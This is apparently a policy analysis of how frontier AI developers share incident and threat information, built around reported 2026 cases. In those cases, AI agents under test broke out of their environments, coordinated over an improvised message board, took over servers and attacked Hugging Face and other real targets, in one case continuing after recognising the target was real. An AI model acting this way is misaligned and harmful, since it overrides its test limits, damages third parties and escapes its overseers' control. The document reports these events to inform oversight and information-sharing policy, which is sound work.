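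Sharing centers exist to make this kind of match. Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that it had extracted threat indicators, but didn't list them in the post. If it had sent the list to the main AI developers that day, somebody at OpenAI might have recognized the company's server up to four days sooner. This assumes that Hugging Face had already found the server's name, and neither company has said when that happened. Those four days mattered to OpenAI too, because on July 19 the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

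Hugging Face is not one of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, so it couldn't have sent its list through the forum's March 2025 agreement. It could either phone individual companies or publish, and it chose to publish.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

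These dates fall 56, 24 and 16 days before OpenAI's public disclosure. As far as the responders knew on July 5, the incident was a near-miss, because the damage was internal and they had no outside victim to notify. The FMF's exchange ought to handle this sort of event well.

On July 6, OpenAI told one outside company, JFrog, about a flaw in the server software JFrog makes. The notice was quick and appropriate for a software maker, but Anthropic or Google would have needed to know that agents under test had taken over a server and were using it to trade messages. OpenAI has published nothing indicating that it sent such a warning.

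OpenAI could hardly have warned its rivals in early July, because its internal team hadn't gotten the problem across to the people in charge. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or grasp what it meant, although the internal team had seen it in May. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

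After the attack, a confidential channel could still have been useful. When OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on July 21, it mentioned a previously unknown flaw in "third-party software" but didn't name the product, JFrog's Artifactory, until an update on July 28. OpenAI presumably withheld the name, as is normal practice, so that attackers couldn't exploit the flaw before JFrog fixed it. Other AI developers that let their agents install software through Artifactory would have wanted the name at once. OpenAI may have told them privately, but otherwise they had to wait a week to learn it.

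### How one disclosure led to another

There is good evidence that OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began reviewing its cyber tests on July 23, two days after the announcement, and cites it as the reason. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By July 24 it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three cases, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April.

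OpenAI's agents broke out through an unknown software flaw, while Claude used an internet connection left open by mistake. The warning could still help Anthropic, because hearing that supposedly sealed tests might not be sealed was reason enough to check its own.

This also contradicts Gordon and colleagues' model, in which a firm that receives security knowledge from a rival cuts back its own work. OpenAI's news made each hour of searching at Anthropic more likely to find something, and Anthropic searched more. This is only one case, though, and the publicity around the break-in also gave Anthropic reasons to search that a private message from a rival would not have.

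An earlier warning might have prevented some of the harm. In a letter to Anthropic on September 2, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) dated the case involving an internal research model to June. If OpenAI had passed on what its team saw in late May, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic could have found the April break-in about eight weeks sooner and closed the connection before the June break-in. I am not confident, though, that Anthropic would have reacted that quickly.

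A report of odd behavior on a test server, with no known victim, is much less alarming than news that a rival's agents have hacked a well-known company.

Anthropic's search was incomplete too. It relied on an AI agent to look through the records and missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs, including the January case, in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It might not have found the case without that outside review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

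The public reports gave other developers technical information as well as a warning. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic thanks OpenAI for publishing details of the Hugging Face attack, which Anthropic used to build simulated tests for its own models. Testing models is one of the nine uses covered by the FMF agreement, but these details were available to everyone, including developers outside the FMF.

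### The contractor they had in common

Irregular, a security testing company based in Tel Aviv, built the tests in all four Anthropic cases. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular also ran the test environments in Meta's case and in an OpenAI case that OpenAI reported on August 4, which was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Google's May test was also Irregular's, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer.

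Anthropic could see only that its own tests had an open internet connection. As the shared contractor, Irregular could check whether it had made the same mistake for its other customers, which no single customer could do. It could then have asked every customer to search for unexpected internet traffic, without mentioning Anthropic.

It isn't public whether Irregular warned OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27 and published its account on July 30. OpenAI reported its case five days later, and Meta reported its own the next day. Irregular may have warned the two developers privately, or they may have read Anthropic's post and checked their own records. An Irregular spokesperson said Meta's case came from the same issue as Anthropic's, so Irregular had connected those two cases by then.

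Google's confirmation came about 54 days after Anthropic notified Irregular. Either Irregular warned Google promptly and Google kept the matter quiet for weeks, or Irregular failed to promptly send a customer with the same problem a warning that would have taken minutes to write. Both would be poor results, but it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which happened, and Google may have found the case by itself much earlier.

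Irregular declined to say whether there had been more incidents than the ones Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta announced, and the "key findings" it later published included no total and no new information, The Record reports. In early August it said there were no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That could well have been true of its test environments, which it may have fixed by then, but it didn't mean that everyone affected had been found, since Anthropic's January case and Google's May case both became public later.

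It is also unclear whether anyone noticed the open connection before July. Anthropic says neither company knew about it until Anthropic's review. Casar asked whether staff at either company had seen unusual outbound traffic and who was responsible for checking the network logs. He complained that Anthropic's reply didn't address these questions.

Irregular had reasons for caution. Its contracts probably restrict what it can tell one customer about another's tests, and warning all of them would have drawn attention to its own mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't depend on AI developers for income, handled a comparable problem more openly. In August, according to The Record, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had sent phishing emails to real developers and planted malicious code in a real software project during one of the institute's tests.

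Developers can also learn from each other's incidents through shared contractors, without exchanging information directly. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, to tell the model which systems are off limits, and to monitor it in real time. A testing company that adopts these practices for Anthropic will probably use them for its other customers too. METR has examined OpenAI's case and agreed to investigate Anthropic's, so it may notice a common cause that neither company could see alone, though confidentiality terms may limit what it can tell them.

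### Whether anyone used the 2025 agreement

The main public accounts contain no sign that the companies used the FMF agreement. OpenAI says it worked with Hugging Face, JFrog, the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research in its response, but mentions no work with a rival developer. Anthropic's posts of July 30 and August 31 refer to OpenAI's public disclosure and don't mention the FMF. As of September 10, the latest item on the FMF's news list was its February update.

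This silence is only weak evidence that nobody used the agreement. The exchange is confidential, and a company explaining a break-in to the public has no particular reason to mention it. Anthropic also left the FMF out of its February post on distillation. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing safety among themselves, so they could have warned each other outside the agreement.

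The independent review of OpenAI's case couldn't have settled the matter. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together. The period it covers ended three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so it excludes any later messages between OpenAI and its rivals.

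Anthropic's own explanation is better evidence, at least for the weeks before July 21. Anthropic started its search two days after the public announcement and said the announcement prompted it. If OpenAI had sent it a clear warning in June or early July, it would probably have started then. So either Anthropic got no warning through the FMF or any other private channel, or it got one and didn't act on it. Casar asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk, and by his account Anthropic didn't fully answer.

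### Whether a developer's own failures are covered

Even a company eager to share information would have had trouble deciding what the agreement covered, because none of its three categories was obviously written for cases where a developer's own model attacks someone else.

The FMF's threats category covers attempts to break into or manipulate a frontier model, but in these cases the model was the intruder. One exchange among OpenAI's agents does fit the wording as an attempt to manipulate a frontier model, though the FMF surely had outside attackers in mind. An agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead.

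OpenAI's case fits better under capabilities of concern, which include offensive hacking and autonomous action. Its agents found previously unknown flaws and ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, so a warning about what such models can do would have been well within scope. Claude got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so rivals would have learned little about its abilities. The new information concerned its tendencies, since it attacked a real company without anyone asking it to, and Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real.

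A dangerous tendency could count as a vulnerability, since the FMF defines that as a flaw that may compromise a model's safety or intended function. But all its published examples involve an outsider doing something to the model. Whether a case qualifies also depends on the company's diagnosis, which can change. On July 30 Anthropic considered its cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, so there was arguably no flaw in the model to report. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which is a flaw in the model. A company that waited to be sure of the category would have sent its warning weeks late.

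The most useful fact for Meta and Google was that Irregular's test environments had been connected to the internet, and this fact fits the agreement least well. It was an ordinary network mistake by a contractor, not a flaw in a model, an attack on one or a dangerous ability. It is also hard to call it unique to frontier AI, which is the agreement's stated subject. A generous reading of the vulnerabilities category could include the systems that contain a model during testing, and the FMF could remove the doubt by saying so.

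OpenAI had the same difficulty internally. It concluded that its agents' behavior did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is writing new rules on who must be told about such behavior and when. Under those rules, OpenAI would notify affected parties where appropriate, which would have included Hugging Face but not necessarily Anthropic.

A developer's lawyers might object even to a report that clearly qualified. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, and The Record predicted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that the incident would raise questions about liability. A company that tells five competitors how its model broke into someone's systems creates five sets of records that a court might later demand. If sharing is voluntary, as the FMF's descriptions suggest, the lawyers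 can advise waiting until the company is ready to tell everyone.

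## Wider channels: the AI-ISAC plan, Gold Eagle and the SAFE proposal

The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) exchange does not include Hugging Face, or the banks, hospitals and volunteer programmers who have to protect themselves from what frontier models can do. Three other channels would each reach some of them: the AI-ISAC, a planned federal center; Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws; and the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which an industry group has proposed. Developers also talk privately with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

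| | AI-ISAC | Gold Eagle | SAFE | Channels to CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | AI companies, infrastructure operators and government (planned) | Federal agencies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and open-source groups; anyone may report a flaw | Organizations across the AI industry (proposed) | Each developer separately, with the government |
| What passes through | Threats to and from AI | Flaws that AI finds in ordinary software | AI security incidents and near misses | Largely undisclosed |
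| Who runs it | Homeland Security (planned) | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | An independent body that no vendor controls (proposed) | The Commerce Department |
| What protects contributors | Undecided | The 2015 Act, for information that qualifies | A promise of confidentiality | The terms of each arrangement, largely undisclosed |
| Operating in December 2026? | No sign of a launch | Yes, with a reporting tool since August | Unclear; still a draft in August | In use as of June |

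### The AI-ISAC plan

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC to serve a technology rather than an infrastructure sector. Companies in one sector tend to run similar equipment and face similar attackers, but members of an AI-ISAC would have less in common. For example, an AI developer wants to see the working jailbreak, while a water utility wants to know what attackers can newly do this month. The center would therefore start with the same relevance problem as the federal indicator program.

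Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, using the phrase "pre-decisional memo" for the center's status on February 3, 2026, six months after the plan. He said officials were weighing a couple of options and gave no launch date. They didn't want to duplicate what private groups already did, but they feared that a badly designed center would drive the industry to create a parallel one. No launch had become public by the start of December, more than 16 months after the plan.

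The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own sharing center, had argued from the start that no new center was needed. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing and custom malware don't have their own ISACs. If the government knows of an AI-driven threat, it can already tell the existing centers. The IT-ISAC would lose some of its role to a new center, but its argument is sound for attacks that criminals carry out with AI, because a bank needs to see those alongside every other attack. The argument is weaker for flaws in the models themselves, which only a few companies can fix.

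The state of CISA may also have contributed to the delay. The Trump administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Geller noted in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), that CISA was also missing from the White House's public discussion of the new task force.

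The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give developers free services and tailored threat intelligence. But a former Homeland Security official says in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) that naming a federal lead for AI security would start a bureaucratic turf war.

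An AI-ISAC would depend on joint conversations between several companies and the government, and companies would also want to know what legal protection they have in those conversations. A framework called CIPAC used to cover them. As of February, the administration had not confirmed that CIPAC's planned replacement, ANCHOR, would offer the same protection, according to the think tank FDD (2026).

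### How Gold Eagle handles a software flaw

Gold Eagle moved much faster. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days from June 2 to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with CISA, the National Security Agency and volunteers from industry. The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14, 12 days late.

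Gold Eagle and the FMF's exchange use the word "vulnerabilities" differently. Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in other software, such as a web browser or a hospital's records system, while the FMF's members share information about flaws in AI models. The Hugging Face attack involved both kinds. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, which is the kind Gold Eagle exists to get fixed. The flaw in the models that led the agents to attack a third party would be a matter for the FMF, if its categories cover it.

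This distinction is less clear in law. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a statute that defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help defeat a security control. A model's susceptibility to a particular jailbreak arguably qualifies. But the disclosure process is designed for vendors that issue a patch and a public notice telling users to install it. It suits jailbreaks poorly because a notice containing the prompt would give it to attackers.

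To see how the clearinghouse works, suppose a bank's security team uses an AI model to examine an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. The model finds that a malformed file can make the library run an attacker's code. Three volunteers maintain the library, and thousands of companies use it.

The bank submits the finding to Gold Eagle, which CISA opened in August as an additional reporting route for AI-enabled findings. Traditional vulnerability reports still go to VINCE, an older platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts for CISA. VINCE accepts anonymous reports. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, a reporter who leaves contact details can join the discussion with the software's makers. The bank would probably do so, because the volunteers will have questions.

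Gold Eagle then checks that the flaw is real, presumably by reproducing it. This check is needed because AI models can produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive noted that open-source developers had told reporters they were overwhelmed by AI-generated bug reports, some of them startlingly accurate.

The clearinghouse then checks for duplicates. If a dozen companies run the same model on the same library, many of them will find the same flaw. Such overlap makes pooling jailbreaks less valuable, but it makes a clearinghouse more useful here, because the three volunteers receive one case instead of twelve. The order also directs the clearinghouse to "deconflict" scanning, so in principle the companies could divide up the software before they start.

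If the report meets the program's requirements, a case is opened in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov. At the July launch, lawyers and reporters described the reverse order, with reports entering through VINCE and then passing to Gold Eagle for triage. In VINCE, the coordinators, the volunteers and the bank agree on a fix. A White House official told CNN that a team of government and industry engineers would help triage, prioritize and fix flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). That help may matter more to the three volunteers than the warning itself.

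Finally the maintainers release the patched library, and VINCE publishes the flaw and the suggested remedy. The thousands of companies that use the library must still install the new version before attackers read the notice and write an exploit. Gold Eagle can't make the companies install it or the volunteers write the patch, because it can coordinate but not give orders, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains.

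Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the program to help organizations decide what to patch first. This would be useful because AI now finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, told a security conference in August that defenders needed "ruthless prioritization".

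The White House has declined to name the companies taking part, so it is hard to tell which AI developers contribute, or whether any contribute much. It referred to open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that developers of open-source AI models are also included, and SC Media expected Anthropic to join.

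The terms for contributors were also slow to appear. On July 29, two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no guidance on how companies could participate, what confidentiality applied, or how officials would rank flaws. A senior official told The Record that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes the clearinghouse possible. A software flaw fits that Act's definitions much more clearly than a jailbreak does, so contributors to Gold Eagle start with better legal protection than members of the FMF. Even so, a legal alert on Mondaq advises companies to check whether the Act covers everything they plan to do through Gold Eagle, and to seek protection in contract terms if it doesn't. Those terms will matter much more if Congress lets the Act lapse on December 11.

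### The SAFE proposal

Gold Eagle has no obvious way to handle a report that an AI agent left its test environment. On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance proposed an exchange for such cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that the alliance has more than 120 technology organizations. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, described the plan and invited others to help write the rules.

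Under the draft, a company would confidentially report an AI security incident or near miss, and any affected organization would get timely notice. Reviewers would then look for causes throughout the system, including the model, its safeguards and tools, the environment it ran in, the people monitoring it and the suppliers involved. They would aim to learn from the case rather than assign blame. Where appropriate, SAFE would turn the lesson into something other companies could use, such as a test, a detection rule or a recommended configuration.

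This scope fits the 2026 break-ins better than the FMF agreement's does, because SAFE's reviews would include suppliers such as Irregular and the test environments they build. If a developer had reported Irregular's open internet connection through such an exchange in July, SAFE could have published a short program that checks a test environment for outbound connections, without naming the developer or the contractor. Every company that runs such tests could have used the program within days.

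Near misses may be the best reason to build a wider channel. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that breaches make headlines, but incidents in which an agent probes a boundary and fails are never published. He also argued that existing disclosure systems don't suit agents, because there is often no patch to issue and the behavior may not recur in the same way. A company running a similar agent would still want to know which boundary the first agent probed, and how.

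The sender of a report would also be harder to identify among 120 organizations than among the FMF's six members. But the risk of leaks grows with the size of the group, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone deliberately build one that escapes. SAFE could limit this risk by sharing the details of the incident only with a small review team and publishing only the remedy.

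SAFE's promise of confidentiality looks weak compared with a statute. The draft says SAFE would respect existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, so a court order or a reporting duty would presumably override the promise. A contractor's agreement not to discuss one customer's tests with another might override it too. The companies with the most useful information to share, those whose models have just broken into someone's systems, also have the most reason to fear a lawsuit.

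The draft also gives no single vendor control of the findings, which should reassure firms that compete with NVIDIA or buy its chips. The largest developers still may not report their failures to a body this broad, since they already have the FMF and their own government contacts. It is unclear whether SAFE has begun taking reports. If it does, the industry will have built something close to the parallel group that Andersen hoped the AI-ISAC would make unnecessary.

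### What developers tell the government

Many frontier developers have voluntary two-way channels with the US government, including CAISI, according to Meserole. His testimony cites a May 2026 Guardian article on an agreement to let officials review models for national security risks before release. The companies apparently included Google, Microsoft and xAI, so the government can hear from a developer that the FMF can't reach.

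Such channels connect the government to each company separately, so the companies don't automatically hear from one another. If three developers each told CAISI about a jailbreak that worked on their models, CAISI might be the only body to notice that it was the same jailbreak. It could warn other developers only if the terms allowed it, and the developers haven't published those terms.

The executive order describes a more formal version for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order calls for terms on confidentiality, intellectual property, security, insider risk, use and nondisclosure. The government would run classified tests and share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory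 licensing.

Companies still worry about what happens to information after they hand it over, including whether it will be published. The 2015 Act's exemption from freedom-of-information requests probably doesn't cover a test result showing that an unreleased model is good at biology. The developer would have to rely on more general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

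The other fear is enforcement. In June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the government put export controls on two Anthropic models following Amazon's warning about a jailbreak. The order's assurance made no difference because licensing wasn't involved. The case gives developers a reason for caution, though it doesn't show that officials punish companies for candor, since Anthropic itself hadn't reported the jailbreak to the government.

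Much of the information that developers would worry most about sharing has the weakest protection. The 2015 Act limits how regulators can use an attacker's network address, which reveals little about the developer that shares it, but those limits may not cover a warning about the developer's own model.

Some laws require developers to report incidents. California's frontier AI law gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, starting in 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under all three laws, reports go to an authority, and competitors may learn nothing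 they can use.

The White House's AI task force discussed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information at a meeting on November 12, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also discussed ways for infrastructure companies to report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA's account doesn't mention a similar assurance for AI developers.

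### A fusion center or stronger existing channels

Meserole told Congress that policymakers should strengthen existing channels instead of creating entirely new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster and works better. He runs one of those channels, but later events partly support his view. The White House announced Gold Eagle, which drew on the existing VINCE platform, 42 days after the order. The AI-ISAC, a new institution, still hasn't visibly opened.

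Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, thinks the existing channels leave out the most important information. She argues for an AI threat fusion center, where government and industry would combine what they know. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the June dispute over Anthropic's models as a "pickup game" in which officials and companies invented the rules as they went, without an agreed set of facts.

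She worries more about biological weapons. Cyberattacks are common, and defenders have years of practice exchanging unclassified information about them, but attempts to make biological weapons are rare, and what the government knows about them is usually highly classified. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a weapons program is stuck on one production step, while an AI developer sees an account asking careful questions about that same step. The agency doesn't see the account, and the developer sees nothing to set it apart from thousands of researchers' accounts, so only someone with both pieces of information could recognize the danger.

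Developers already have channels to CAISI, so Hersman goes too far in writing that there are no established mechanisms for sharing biological risks between government and industry. The FMF's exchange also covers biological threats, though only among companies. But she is right that a channel built to collect reports from companies doesn't give them classified intelligence in return, and strengthening it wouldn't necessarily change that. Other think tanks have reached similar conclusions. By her account, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share national security intelligence with developers.

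A fusion center would find it hard to win developers' trust. FS-ISAC keeps most regulators out of its exchange, but a fusion center would put companies in regular contact with a government that made one of them withdraw two models in June. Unless the center's analysts were barred from passing a company's reports to enforcement officials, developers' lawyers would probably advise them to receive information but share little. A strict bar, however, could prevent officials from acting on a warning that justified action. The center would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and companies would want to know in advance what counted as an emergency.

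Early-warning proposals are less demanding. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at IAPS, adapts the process that researchers use to report software flaws. Whoever discovers that a model has a dangerous ability would report it to a government coordinator, who would pass the report to the agencies best placed to prepare a defense. For example, if a developer found that its unreleased model could help people evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the suppliers could improve those checks before the model came out. Such a warning wouldn't require the government to reveal intelligence, and the recipient could do more in response than test its own model.

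The 30-day window in the executive order could serve the same purpose, but only for hacking. The order directs the National Security Agency to decide which models qualify by testing their cyber capabilities, so a model with exceptional biology capabilities would not qualify if its hacking ability were ordinary.

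## Antitrust law and what competitors may tell one another

AI developers are competitors, so US antitrust law limits what they may agree to do, whichever channel they use to warn one another. The main limit is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". Almost any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a bakery that orders a year's flour from one mill will buy less from the others. The Supreme Court therefore applies Section 1 only to unreasonable restraints, according to a guide for AI companies by the law firm Holland & Knight.

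Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a developer that delays a model because its own testers are worried doesn't violate it, even if every rival benefits. Two developers may well violate it if they promise each other to delay.

The Justice Department can bring criminal charges for the clearest violations, and it shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins recovers three times its losses. A developer's lawyers therefore have to consider lawsuits from customers and smaller rivals as well as federal enforcement.

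### Agreements that are illegal in themselves

Courts treat some agreements among competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se". The usual examples are agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or restrict output. The plaintiff must prove that the companies made the agreement but doesn't have to prove that it harmed competition, and the companies can't defend it by showing that they meant well.

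Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. A judge looks at what the agreement does, its history and the companies' reasons for adopting it, then weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. This gives defendants a much better chance of winning, but a case can take years and require extensive economic evidence.

An agreement that restricts competition can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument without deciding whether low bids were dangerous, because only Congress can decide that an industry should compete less.

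AI companies would be making nearly the same argument if they agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous, but not if they exchanged jailbreaks so that each could repair its own model, because they would still compete and their customers would get safer products.

### How courts treat exchanges of information

In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court considered plasterboard makers who had telephoned one another to check what price a rival was offering a particular customer. They said they did this to comply with the law against price discrimination. The Court rejected this defense but declined to make exchanging prices illegal in itself, because better information can sometimes make a market work better. The effect on competition depends on the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged, and exchanging current prices carries the greatest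 risk.

In *Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001), a federal appeals court held that an exchange of information can violate Section 1 through its effects, even without a separate agreement to fix prices or salaries. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that 14 oil companies had swapped detailed salary data and used it to hold down pay. The court revived her case, which a trial judge had dismissed, but didn't decide whether the companies had broken the law.

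The appeals court looked at whether the data were current or historical, whether they identified individual companies, and whether the public could see them. It also asked whether companies in the market could easily coordinate, for example because there were few of them. The court would have worried much less about a published exchange of last year's average salaries than about a private exchange of next year's pay plans.

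Because of the market's structure, a court would look closely at what frontier AI companies tell one another. Only a handful of companies compete at the highest level, and some own parts of others. AI Central's newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

Passing the information through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) doesn't make it lawful. The oil companies in *Todd* used a consultant to compile their data. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that two recent appeals court rulings on pricing software both depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. But those cases were about pay and prices, and no public account of the FMF's exchange mentions either.

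### What the agencies said in 2014

Some companies' lawyers had advised them not to share cyber threat information with competitors. On April 10, 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement to correct this. They wrote that they did not believe antitrust was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", as Just Security quotes them. The agencies expected "properly designed" sharing to raise few concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014).

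According to the Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*, the two agencies reasoned that threat information is usually technical and limited in kind, which makes it very different from current or future prices, output or business plans. The National Law Review quotes their warning that companies should not use sharing as "a cover to fix prices, allocate markets, or otherwise limit competition".

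This reassures a company because its lawyers can compare a proposed exchange with a description of what both federal agencies consider harmless. If a report contains an attacker's address and nothing about sales, the lawyers can approve it quickly and may be able to approve all similar reports in advance.

Courts may find the agencies' statement persuasive, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Braverman (2014) pointed out in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that it also didn't reduce anyone's liability under privacy laws. Congress went further with the exemption in the 2015 Act. The statement, like the Act, was about attacks on computer systems, so it doesn't clearly cover dangerous biological advice from a model.

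### Four things one developer might tell another

No court appears to have ruled on any of the exchanges below, so their ratings are based on the reasoning in *Gypsum*, *Todd* and the 2014 statement.

| What the developer shares | Does it reveal future products or plans? | What a rival can do with it for security | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak of a released model | No | Test and repair its own model | Low |
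| Account traces of a distillation campaign | No, but they may reveal customers | Search its own accounts | Low, unless the companies agree whom to cut off |
| An unreleased model's biological-risk score | Yes | Run the same test on its own model | Uncertain |
| A planned release date | Yes | Usually nothing | High |

Suppose a developer sends its rivals a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats its model's safeguards, along with the prompt's success rate and the version of the model, which is already on sale. This closely resembles a report of a software flaw. Rivals can't use the information to set prices, and it helps them improve their products.

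The antitrust risk rises if the companies go on to agree on how their models will behave. A paper on good practice for chemistry questions leaves each developer free to answer more or fewer of them than its rivals. If all six companies promised to refuse the same questions, a biotechnology company that wanted a more permissive model could not get one from any of them. The six would have to defend their promise, perhaps as a reasonable safety standard.

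Account traces might be network addresses, stolen payment cards, or an instruction that thousands of fraudulent accounts repeated. These are much like the threat signatures the agencies had in mind in 2014. But the accounts may also belong to a reseller with legitimate customers, and a list of who buys how much from a developer is commercial information. The sender can reduce the antitrust risk by sharing only the signs of fraud.

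The recipients' next steps matter more. A developer that checks its own records and decides for itself whether to ban the reseller has acted alone. If three developers agree to ban the reseller, it could accuse them of a group boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal per se. Even separate bans might look coordinated if all three came the day after a meeting, so each company would want a record of its own reasons.

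This helps explain why FMF members had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it. They seem more cautious about identification than the law requires, at least for purely technical signs. Their caution about countermeasures is more reasonable, though they could probably discuss which technical defenses work as long as each member stayed free to choose its own.

**A biological-risk score.** Now suppose the developer reveals that its unreleased model scored 70% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which trained biologists average 50%. The figure is current and secret, belongs to one company, and describes a future product, so it fails all of the tests in *Todd*. A rival whose model scores 30% may hurry to catch up, but one whose model scores 90% may decide it can safely delay its launch or keep its price high. The exchange can therefore weaken competition even if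 neither company promises anything.

Yet the score also has a real security use, because developers who learn of it can check their own models for the same ability before release. Under the rule of reason, a judge would probably ask whether the companies could have got this benefit while revealing less. The developer could say only that its model had crossed a danger threshold, or it could give the score to the FMF's staff, who would tell the others that "one member" had seen a worrying result and recommend the test. Either method would reduce the antitrust risk, as would keeping the score away from anyone who sets prices or plans products. Waiting until the model was on sale would reduce it further, but by then the warning might be too late.

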